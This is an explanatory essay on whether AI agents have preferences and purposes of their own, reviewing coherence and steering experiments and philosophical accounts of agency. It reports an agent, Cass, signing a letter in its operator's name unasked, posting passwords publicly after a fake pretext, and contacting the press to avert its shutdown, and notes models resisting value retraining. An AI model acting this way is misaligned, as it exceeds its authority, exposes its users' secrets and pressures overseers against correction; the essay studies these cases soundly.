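The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the framework breaks a user's goal into steps, then finds and installs the tools it needs. Fry released a video about the experiment in May, and the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommended it that month. Human Resources Director published a fuller account, *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), in November.

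Cass had about two weeks, with access to an email account, social media and a payment card. Its first tasks were small. When the team asked it to report a pothole in Greenwich, it filed a complaint and then, without being asked, wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. It failed to buy 50 paperclips because it couldn't get past websites' checks for bots, and the attempt cost more than $100 in AI usage. It also designed a mug with a programmers' joke on it and opened an online shop, without being told how.

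The team then told Cass that if the shop hadn't made a sale by 9 a.m., they would switch it off and erase its memory. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, mentioning the deadline and the threat. It also pitched the mug to the Science Museum and sent many messages and posts. It sold no mugs, so it didn't save itself that way, and the experimenters had created the danger.

There are at least three ways to explain the burst of activity. Cass may have had a preference for continuing to exist and reacted to the threat. It may have treated staying switched on as a subgoal, since it couldn't run a shop once switched off. Or the model may have continued a familiar kind of story, because human writing contains many characters who plead for their lives. Barandiaran and Almendros's term "purpose-structured" fits the last explanation well.

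The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, Fry's team could have given Cass the same deadline with no threat, or threatened to delete some other agent. They could also have offered to keep Cass running if it closed the shop, which would have set its survival against its task. The letter to the member of Parliament is another reason for caution, because it shows that Cass went beyond its instructions even when its survival wasn't at stake.

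Another episode is weaker evidence of a wish to survive than it first appears. The team introduced Cass to an engineer called George, who was really Fry using a different phone number, and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George then claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over passwords and access keys and posted them on a public website. An agent that valued its memory above its instructions might do this, but so might one that tends to follow the latest persuasive message.

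Even if the threat did motivate Cass, it isn't clear that Cass had a stake of its own. If Fry had written the same words without intending to delete anything, Cass would have sent the same emails. If she had planned to delete Cass without saying so, it would presumably have kept running the shop as before. Its behaviour depended on the sentence in its input, whether or not there was any danger, whereas a bacterium that runs out of sugar is in trouble even if nobody tells it.

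People also learn of dangers by being told, but a warning only informs them of a threat to something they already want. A woman who hears that her building is on fire runs outside, even if the alarm is false, because she already wanted to stay alive. For Cass's stake to be its own in the same way, Cass would have to learn from the prompt of a threat to something that already mattered to it. The most plausible candidate is its memory, since the notes are much of what made this loop Cass rather than another copy of the same model. Yet the notes would have stayed on a disk indefinitely without any upkeep from Cass, and they depended on mug sales only because Fry's team said they did.

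That dependence would be real if an agent had to cover its computing costs from its own sales and stopped when the money ran out. Its activity would then help to keep it running, whether or not a prompt described the arrangement. Cass used more than $100 of computing on paperclips, but somebody else paid. Franklin mentioned to List that Argentina's government was considering whether to recognise AI-run corporations as legal entities, so a self-funding agent is no longer a purely imaginary case. There would be more reason to attribute a goal to a business of that kind than to Cass, though the goal might belong to the business and not to the language model it used.

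## Tests of whether language models' preferences hold together

Cass worked hard to promote its mug shop, but it also put that work at risk by posting passwords on a public website, where any stranger could have used them to interfere. People sometimes undermine their own goals too, but a system that did so all the time would achieve very little, and there would be hardly any reason to say that it had goals. It would lack coherence, or unity of purpose, which means trading goals off stably enough that one action does not defeat the purpose of another.

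### Shea's argument for coherence

In April 2026 the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in *Representation and Agency* that coherence belongs in any account of what makes an AI system an agent. In his example, he is at a buffet and wants to eat, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, and they will think less of him if he gorges himself. He therefore has to weigh food against their opinion in a fairly consistent way. If a guest eats very little on her first trip to the table to impress her friends, then piles her plate high on the second while they watch, she eats less than if she had ignored them from the start and still loses their good opinion. This can happen even if she is excellent at working out how to get what she wants at each moment.

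Behaviour-based accounts of agency require coherence, though they rarely mention it. An instrumentalist such as Dennett attributes a goal to a system because its behaviour fits a pattern, and a system that keeps undoing its own actions doesn't show such a pattern. The formal measures of goal-directedness also require coherence, so a mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time and away from it the other half scores zero.

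Realists look for internal representations of the right kind, and they can establish each one separately. Sprevak and Fallon call this approach "piecemeal" in *Intro to the Symposium*. A system could contain real representations of two goals, finishing a report quickly and checking every figure, and have good methods for pursuing both. If it switched between them every minute, it would achieve neither, yet it could still meet a realist's conditions. Shea thinks agents characteristically have mechanisms to prevent this, so realists should add coherence to their conditions.

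He also thinks more sophisticated systems have a greater need for such mechanisms. A thermostat with one setpoint has nothing to trade off, but a coding agent that has to balance speed, passing tests and its user's instructions can undermine its own goals in many ways.

It is less clear how much incoherence an agent may show. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, which makes a system more or less like an agent, rather than as a threshold. He also accepts that in people "substantial incoherence is normal", so it would be unfair to deny that a language model is an agent because its preferences are sometimes inconsistent. A better standard might be how much a system loses by being inconsistent. People lose nothing when their favourite film changes with their mood, but they do lose out if they change career every month.

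### Whether one ranking fits a model's choices

Most experiments on language models test a narrower property, transitivity. If a system prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle, and acting on them can lose it money. A system that starts with A would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It would then have A again, but less money.

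The newest test found a good deal of instability. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models (versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama) pairs of short stories. Each story violated a moral principle such as loyalty, fairness or care for others, and the model had to choose the worse violation. There were six sets of stories, from more to less severe, and each model saw every pair in both orders. This produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. Instead of asking each question many times, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then compared the choices with three standards:

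| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking agrees with at least half of the choices in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking agrees with at least nine-tenths of the choices in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The choices could come from drawing at random among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six. But even where a ranking existed, it often depended on which story came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst of seven kinds of wrong to the second mildest. Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral choices show similar reversals. They ran all five models without step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons first may answer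 differently.

Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets removed the instability. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A small example with invented numbers shows how averaging can create a ranking that no single set had. Each figure is the probability that the model calls the first violation worse than the second.

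| Presentation | X worse than Y | Y worse than Z | X worse than Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | X, then Y, then Z |

This matters for the best-known evidence that models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. In their version each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends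 on $z$, the gap between the two averages scaled by the variances:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}},\qquad \Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts $z$ into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts all the choices well, the preferences are coherent in this sense.

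Larger models' preferences were more definite and fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. But they pooled answers from the two orders of each pair, which Wasson and colleagues found can hide disagreement, so the low figure is weaker evidence about what a model will choose when it sees a question once, in one form.

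Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised a related doubt by changing the form of the question. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They varied whether the possible answers ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

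Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model can say that it is indifferent. The low rate of cycles still shows that the models weren't choosing at random, which would have produced many more cycles. But a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight, consistent lean that the model would give up if it could call the options equal. A ranking made of such leans would have almost no importance, even though it would be coherent.

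Models that do well on one test of coherence can fail another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 in economic choices, where 1 means no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same models failed another standard condition of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a choice between two options not depend on a third being available. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question fitted a single dollar value. None passed, and the answers sometimes implied opposite rankings of the same two offers.

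### Several rankings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues treat cycles as noise around one underlying ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think many cycles come from mixing several rankings that are each consistent. They compare this to an election in which three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no single voter has a cycle.

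Researchers gave seven models with downloadable weights four tasks, each with 50 items: judging which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Such cycles remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options the same, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain them.

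The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, drawn at random, with some allowance for guessing. In most cases, it predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, though that number is uncertain because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

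Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings seldom fitted a model's choices. This is compatible with the other result, because several rankings can predict the choices better than one does without predicting them exactly. Not all of the rankings represent values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among American cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. We should therefore be careful about calling a model's moral inconsistencies a clash of values.

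Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" that reflects the many authors and annotators behind its training. The researchers asked their questions in separate conversations, so if that description is right, a cycle spread over thousands of conversations is more like a disagreement among people than like one person defeating her own purposes. The model's preferences may be consistent within each conversation but not across its weights as a whole. For Shea's argument, the important case is an agent that draws on different rankings at different points in the same job. This could easily happen when a job is spread over many sessions, but questionnaires can't measure how often it does.

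### Making models do what they choose

A model's stated preferences are a poor guide to what it will do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

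In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them liked "leisure" questions best, which the researchers wrote to elicit the kind of reflective essay models produce when they can write about anything. Cycles were less frequent in more capable models (correlation −0.67).

Part of this trend may come from a decline in position bias. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, which produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions and to −0.25 on a set of office tasks, and the second figure could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that preferences are incoherent whatever the cause. That is a fair point about coherence, but a model can become more coherent by losing its position bias without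 acquiring values.

They also argue that many of these preferences are models' own "private" ones, because no developer seems to have aimed at them and an aversion to tedious work is bad for business. But they had no access to models before post-training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from. The leisure result could also reflect familiarity. The researchers built those questions from text that models readily produce, so a model that chose the prompt with the most familiar kind of answer would appear to have a taste for reflection.

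Another experiment suggests that stated preferences may not motivate models at all. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by this measure the preferences were very coherent. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

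If a model works harder for outcomes it prefers, the entries it writes for high-ranked outcomes should win most comparisons. They won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives also made no difference. Urging the model to do well produced the better entry in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better entries and the judges were able to recognize them. Entries got worse when the promised outcome was harmful.

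Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. This is convincing for the preferences they tested, but not as a general test of desire. A surgeon may like some patients much more than others and still operate equally carefully on all of them, because her standards don't depend on whom she likes. A model may also doubt that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did other tasks. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends or declines to do without affecting how hard it works.

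### Whether models use the abilities they have

Someone who has a goal normally uses the abilities she has to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing a model's result on a task with the result its abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of acting at random}}{\text{best result its abilities allow}-\text{result of acting at random}}$$

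A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Unlike measures based on a system's success, this one doesn't penalise a model for being bad at something.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. The score is the actual towers' gain over random towers divided by the simulated towers' gain. For example, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm, and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm, the score would be 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

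Most of the eight models fell short of full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the same method could be used to test current agents.

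The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. A low score is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking forty measurements. A model that stops early may be pursuing its assigned goal weakly, or it may be coherently trading that goal off against another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports another kind of lapse, in which goal-like cues unrelated to the task affected an agent's behaviour.

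### Changing a preference inside the model

The standard theory of action requires that a preference cause the action, and none of these experiments shows this directly. Researchers can test for it by changing a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as the model processes text. They can look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a preference, then add or remove it and observe what the model does next.

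Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with Gemma-3-27B:

1. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and fitted a utility to each task.
2. They found a direction in the activations, which they call the preference vector, that predicted the utility of tasks the model had not been tested on.
3. They gave the model two new tasks, added the vector to the activations for one, and subtracted it from those for the other.

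The model chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The original vector also seems to represent more than a task's topic. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", it predicted the model's new choices about cheese very well.

Altering the vector changes the model's choices, which is much stronger evidence of causation than any questionnaire could provide. The vector also predicts the model's ordinary choices, so it is a good candidate for something that plays the role of a desire. This doesn't prove that the model normally chooses by using the vector, since an intervention can change a choice without showing how the model usually makes it.

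Other experiments show why finding a readable pattern isn't enough to establish that it affects a model's behavior. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined a preference for sooner or later rewards. Researchers could read the preference with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but changing it worked best at layers 19 to 22. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that steering changed how often a model took the long-term option, while a control intervention had a much smaller effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations late in an agent's reasoning predicted how settled it was on an action, but the edits the researchers tried did not reliably control what it did. None of those edits was already known to work on this model, so the failure doesn't show that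 the activations are irrelevant.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals rather than preferences. They asked a Qwen coding model to write programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They found a small set of attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output represented the next step. They could usually read that step in plain English a few tokens before the model began to write it. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing a program in another programming language, it typically wrote code for the same step in that language.

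Then, while the model worked on one set of instructions, they gave these heads the internal representation of another set. The model carried out the next step from the substituted instructions about 94% of the time. So a representation of a subgoal guides what this model does, and the model can reach that subgoal by different means.

The experiment also shows that the model gets its subgoal by repeatedly going back to the instructions, comparing them with what it has written so far, and working out what remains. It doesn't seem to form an intention and hold on to it. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal has to be one continuous state. That requirement seems too strict, because a shopper who rereads her list at every shelf still has the goal of buying what is on it. But if someone else wrote the list, rereading it gives us no reason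 to think that the goal originated with her, and the same is true of a model rereading instructions it was given.

Researchers can also intervene by changing a model's prompt. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's beliefs and utilities separately, then predict how its decisions will change when a prompt alters mainly one of them. If the predictions succeed, the model decides as if it had the separate beliefs and utilities that Davidson's theory requires. Wang and colleagues report that this study found only moderate coherence.

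### Whose preferences the tests find

A system's preferences can be stable and cause its behaviour even when its goal is someone else's. A chess program's ranking of positions can be free of cycles and cause every move it makes, but winning is still its programmers' goal. The guest who can't decide between food and her friends has badly organised goals, though they are all her own. Coherence may therefore be part of what makes something an agent, but we can't use it to tell whose purposes the agent has.

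The preference vector provides the most relevant evidence on ownership. Gilg and colleagues instructed Gemma to adopt different personas, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly opposed to those of the usual helpful assistant. The vector they had found in the assistant partly predicted the other personas' preferences, and adding it changed every persona's choices. Under the evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher on the vector than harmless ones.

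Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same whichever persona was active, although the finding above might suggest a single agent with its own preferences behind all the personas. The personas seem to share a mechanism for marking things as good or bad, but what it marks depends largely on the prompt. People presumably share much of their brains' machinery for valuing things too, and they still want different things. But a written instruction to value cruelty doesn't make a person start to value it.

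Some preferences may be hard to change. Researchers have found that some models act to avoid having their values retrained. We might expect this resistance from a system with purposes of its own, but it could equally be a subgoal. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal, including one that a developer supplied, if it keeps pursuing that goal.

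## Nicholas Shea's account of a purpose of one's own

Resistance to retraining doesn't tell us whose goal a model is protecting. Nicholas Shea addresses this question in "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026, and summarises his conclusions in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He thinks that AI agents really have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which only transmit causes and effects, but that the purposes of current AI agents are "externally-imposed", while organisms have purposes of their own.

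Shea holds that current AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Other people often reach a similar conclusion simply because AI systems are artefacts. *Machine Intentions* describes the sceptic's puzzle about how a machine could act of its own accord when its design specification completely determines its purpose. Shea's view allows for goals that nobody intended, so it doesn't need that premise, which fits a thermostat much better than a trained network. Nobody specified, for example, that the CoinRun agent should run past the coin.

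### How a goal can be imposed when nobody wanted it

Someone can impose a goal that nobody wanted, though this sounds contradictory. The thermostat with the drifting sensor was still doing its owner's job, and 23°C was a mistake because of the owner's setting. The CoinRun agent is similar in one respect. It runs at all only because people set up a training process to produce an agent that gets coins, and running past the coin is a mistake only by their standard.

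Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts with ends imposed from outside. Instrumental goals are subgoals that would help with almost any task, such as acquiring resources, seeking power and staying in operation. Fourie regards them as structural features of such systems and thinks people should manage these goals rather than try to eliminate them.

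We could easily go too far in treating an artefact's ends as imposed, though. People will have built or trained every AI system at some point in its history, so we could call its goals imposed whatever it did. Shea must think a system that people made can have goals they didn't impose, because he says AI systems could come to have purposes of their own. We therefore need to know what produces such purposes.

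### How purposes could arise without a designer

Shea writes that purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". His 2018 theory of functions suggests how this could work. In that theory, producing an outcome is a "task function" of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions, and does so for the right sort of reason. Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it in the past helped to establish the behaviour, through evolution, through learning or by helping an organism to persist.

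Honeybees are a good example. A forager that has found flowers dances in the hive, and the dance directs other bees to the nectar.

1. The dance works for flowers in many different places, so it leads bees to nectar fairly reliably.
2. Hives whose bees dance collect more nectar and leave more descendants.
3. Later generations therefore contain more bees that dance.

The dance leads bees to nectar, and this result helps explain why bees dance at all. Nobody had to intend it. This is probably the kind of synergy Shea has in mind. Behaviour that adjusts to circumstances achieves its outcome often enough for selection to preserve it, and selection then gives the behaviour a purpose.

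However, Shea's 2018 list also includes learning, and reinforcement learning is a kind of learning. The CoinRun agent still gets past obstacles because doing so helped it earn reward in training. The theory therefore explains why Shea grants AI systems purposes, but it doesn't explain why those purposes aren't their own.

The most likely difference is what makes something count as success. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar because its ancestors' brains evolved to treat sugar as rewarding, since sugar kept rats alive. The CoinRun agent learned to get past monsters because its programmers awarded 10 points for the coin. They could have awarded the points for falling into lava, and the network would have learned to do that with no ill effects. Experimenters also use rats for their own purposes, but the rat is still after the sugar, so it has a purpose besides theirs.

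Commercial competition complicates this contrast. AI companies retire models that customers dislike and develop the ones they like, so pleasing users helps explain why models that please users exist. That looks quite like the bees' dance. Every step does depend on people choosing what to keep for reasons of their own, but the same is true of sheepdogs. Breeders wanted dogs that herd, yet a sheepdog that rounds up children at a picnic, which serves no farmer's purpose, still seems to be doing something it wants to do.

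The better reply is that sheepdogs' ancestors already had purposes, such as hunting and avoiding danger, before anyone bred them, and breeders adapted those purposes. A language model had nothing comparable for its developers to adapt. Whether a goal is a system's own may therefore depend on the system's other goals as well as on the history of that goal.

### Purposes without life, and Shea's "tiny hints"

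Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes biological agency as the idea that life "devises its own goals". Shea's account doesn't require an agent to devise its goals, since bees seek nectar without having worked out that it is worth finding. It doesn't require biology either. Shea calls the source of purposes "not organocentric" and says that AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, although only life has them so far.

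This might happen in a population of self-copying programs. Suppose someone releases a computer worm whose copies vary slightly, and some copies hide from antivirus software better than others. Those copies survive and spread. After enough generations, most worms hide in ways their author never thought of, and they do so because hiding kept their predecessors running. This explanation would hold even if the author lost interest or died. By the standard of the bees' dance, the worms would then avoid detection for a purpose that isn't their author's.

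Shea says there are already "tiny hints" of this path in AI, but his summary doesn't list them. One candidate is the experiment in *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper that proposes joining a general-purpose reasoning system to a separate source of drive. It reports that an adaptive drive can arise from the consequences of a system's behaviour, without anyone giving the controller a task-specific objective. Because the controllers are temporary, *Artificial Id* attributes agency, in a deliberately narrow sense, to the longer-lasting process that includes the whole population of controllers and the body, rather than to the controller occupying a body at a given moment.

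This is a small step towards what happens with bees, because consequences rather than instructions shape the behaviour. But researchers still set up the process, and we can infer little from the behaviour of a drive about a language agent that gets its task from a prompt. If the result does generalise, it also suggests that we might miss a purpose if we examine only the model that is running today.

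### Cochrane's argument from caring

The philosopher Tom Cochrane agrees with Shea about current systems but makes ownership depend much more closely on life. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he argues that the debate over AI consciousness has skipped the question of whether AI systems have minds at all. Theories of consciousness mostly try to distinguish conscious mental states from unconscious ones, so they assume that there are mental states to begin with.

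To find out whether AI agents have mental states, Cochrane uses Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. He adds that perceiving and thinking are things we do. Someone who looks at a tree is trying to pick out a part of the world, and even a visual experience that seems passive becomes a task once she uses it to find her way. If a mental state is a task performed to achieve a goal, an AI system has mental states only if it has goals of its own. A book has no mental states because, although its words refer to things, the book isn't trying to refer to anything.

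Cochrane accepts that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected subgoals. He compares these to moves in a football match. Running past a defender makes sense only because the player is trying to score, and getting a ball across a line counts as scoring only if someone is playing football. Similarly, he says, an AI system's subgoals are "literally meaningless" apart from the aims that humans set.

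The example supports less than Shea needs, because it shows that a subgoal depends on some larger goal but not where the larger goal has to come from. The player took the goal of scoring from rules that other people wrote. If scoring is still her own goal, something other than its origin must make it so.

Cochrane argues that a genuine agent has goals in order to promote things it cares about, as when someone who is hungry at lunchtime goes to a bakery for a sandwich. He thinks AI agents are unlikely to care about anything independently, because their activity isn't connected to life in the right way. In living things, mental activity develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild the body and keep it alive. His view resembles the enactive view of the bacterium, but he adds that self-maintenance has to lead to caring.

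An agent without any cares quite plausibly has no goals of its own. The connection between caring and staying alive is weaker. People care about what will happen after they die, and some give up their lives for what they care about. Cochrane can say that these concerns grew out of simpler ones, such as hunger, and his wording suggests that he means this. But then he would be describing how caring developed in animals, and he would need a further argument to show that it couldn't develop in any other way. He allows that it could by writing "unlikely".

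Shea's conclusion about minds also doesn't follow from his conclusion about goals. A tune stuck in someone's head doesn't seem to be a task she is performing, yet it is surely a mental state. If some mental states aren't tasks, an AI system could have those states without goals of its own.

Cochrane's and Shea's views differ on the evolving worms. Cochrane would deny that the worms had goals of their own, because they would have no bodies to rebuild and presumably wouldn't care about anything. Shea would have much weaker reasons for denying it.

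### The objection from evolution and upbringing

The main objection to both accounts, which Jeff Sebo raised at the IVADO symposium, is that human goals come from outside too. Nobody chose to like sugar or fear falling. Parents and teachers then spend years shaping what children want, often with a definite result in mind.

Shea's account supports a good reply to the objection that evolution shaped human goals much as developers shape an AI system's. Natural selection has no purposes, so a person's taste for sugar doesn't serve anyone else's purpose. A coding agent's tendency to follow instructions serves the purpose of its developers, who wanted a product that people would pay for.

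This reply doesn't deal with upbringing. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family bakery. They praise her bread, take her to flour mills and discourage her interest in medicine. At thirty she loves running the bakery. Her parents gave her that goal for their own purposes, much as a developer would, but most of us would say the goal is now hers.

### The reply from history

Some philosophers answer that it matters how a person acquired a goal. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has built up her devotion to work over many years. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until brainwashers secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. The two women now want the same things to the same degree, but Ann's devotion seems her own and Beth's doesn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to judge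 and revise her values.

The baker is more like Ann. Her parents influenced her, but she grew up, met people who lived differently and had many opportunities to change her mind.

A language model in its first training is unlike Beth, because it has no values or powers of judgement to bypass. The same is true of a newborn baby. Retraining a model that already had stable values would be closer to Beth's case. So the rule against bypassing, taken by itself, would have an odd consequence. If models had values and could reflect on them, the goals from a model's first training might be its own, while those from a later correction would not.

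A more useful difference is whether questioning has a lasting effect. A child gradually becomes able to question what her parents taught her, and doing so can change her permanently. A language model can criticise its instructions at length, but in an ordinary deployment this doesn't change its weights, and the next conversation starts from the same place. Saved notes could carry some of the criticism forward, so the difference is one of degree, and engineers could reduce it.

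### The reply from endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a reply that doesn't depend on history. Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Frankfurt calls someone who has no preference about which desires move him a "wanton", and he counts small children and non-human animals as wantons.

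On this view, the baker's goal is her own if she wants to be moved by it. Evolution and her upbringing are irrelevant, so the objection no longer applies.

But Beth also endorses her new values, since the brainwashers gave her Ann's attitudes towards them. Anyone who relies only on endorsement must accept that Beth's devotion is her own, or explain why her endorsement doesn't count. The philosopher Gary Watson raised another problem in 1975. The desire not to be an addict is one more desire, so it isn't obvious why it should count as the person's own any more than the craving does.

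Endorsement is also hard to recognise in a language model. A developer can train a model to write that it fully endorses being helpful, or that it resents it, so the statement alone is weak evidence. The unwilling addict gives better evidence when he throws away his supply or asks a friend to lock him in. Similarly, a model's endorsement would need to affect which goals the model acts on, and to persist when the prompt changes. The experiments on Gemma's personas give some reason to doubt that it would persist, because Gemma's preferences depended heavily on which persona it had been told to adopt.

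Endorsement is also a poor general account of what makes a goal an agent's own. The bacterium endorses nothing, and neither does a dog looking for food, but it would be strange to say that the dog's goal is not its own. Whether a goal's status derives from another party's purposes may be a separate question from whether the agent endorses the goal.

### An employee and a coding agent with the same task

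Suppose a hospital gives an employee and a coding agent the same written instructions to move its appointment records to a new system by Friday. Both decide, without being told, to back up the records, write a conversion program and compare a sample of the results with the originals. Judging by this behaviour alone, they are pursuing the same goal in the same way.

The accounts disagree about what lies behind it:

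| Account | Employee | Coding agent | Change that would alter the verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shea | Serves the hospital's purpose and some of her own | Serves only imposed purposes | Purposes arise from its own activity, as they do in nature |
| Cochrane | The backup matters because of things she cares about | The backup matters only because of human aims | It comes to care about things independently, most plausibly by maintaining its own life |
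| History | She took the job, and can reconsider it | Training and instructions supplied its goals | It can judge its goals and revise them lastingly |
| Endorsement | Depends on whether she stands behind the work | No good evidence that it stands behind anything | Its endorsements are stable and control what it does |

If the hospital cancels the project, the employee stops work but still wants her wages, her weekend and perhaps a better job. The coding agent also stops, and it is hard to name anything else it was pursuing, apart from a general tendency to do what users ask. Cancelling the task is a decent practical test for purposes beyond the assigned one, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent might have a purpose that the task doesn't bring out.

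Of the four accounts, only the endorsement account makes the employee's case depend on her attitude. She may think the new system will harm patients and despise herself for helping to install it. She wants the wages but wishes they didn't motivate her. On Frankfurt's account she would then be estranged from what she is doing, and a future coding agent that truly endorsed the same work could have a stronger claim that the work was its own. On Shea's account her unhappiness makes no difference, because the desire for wages is still hers.

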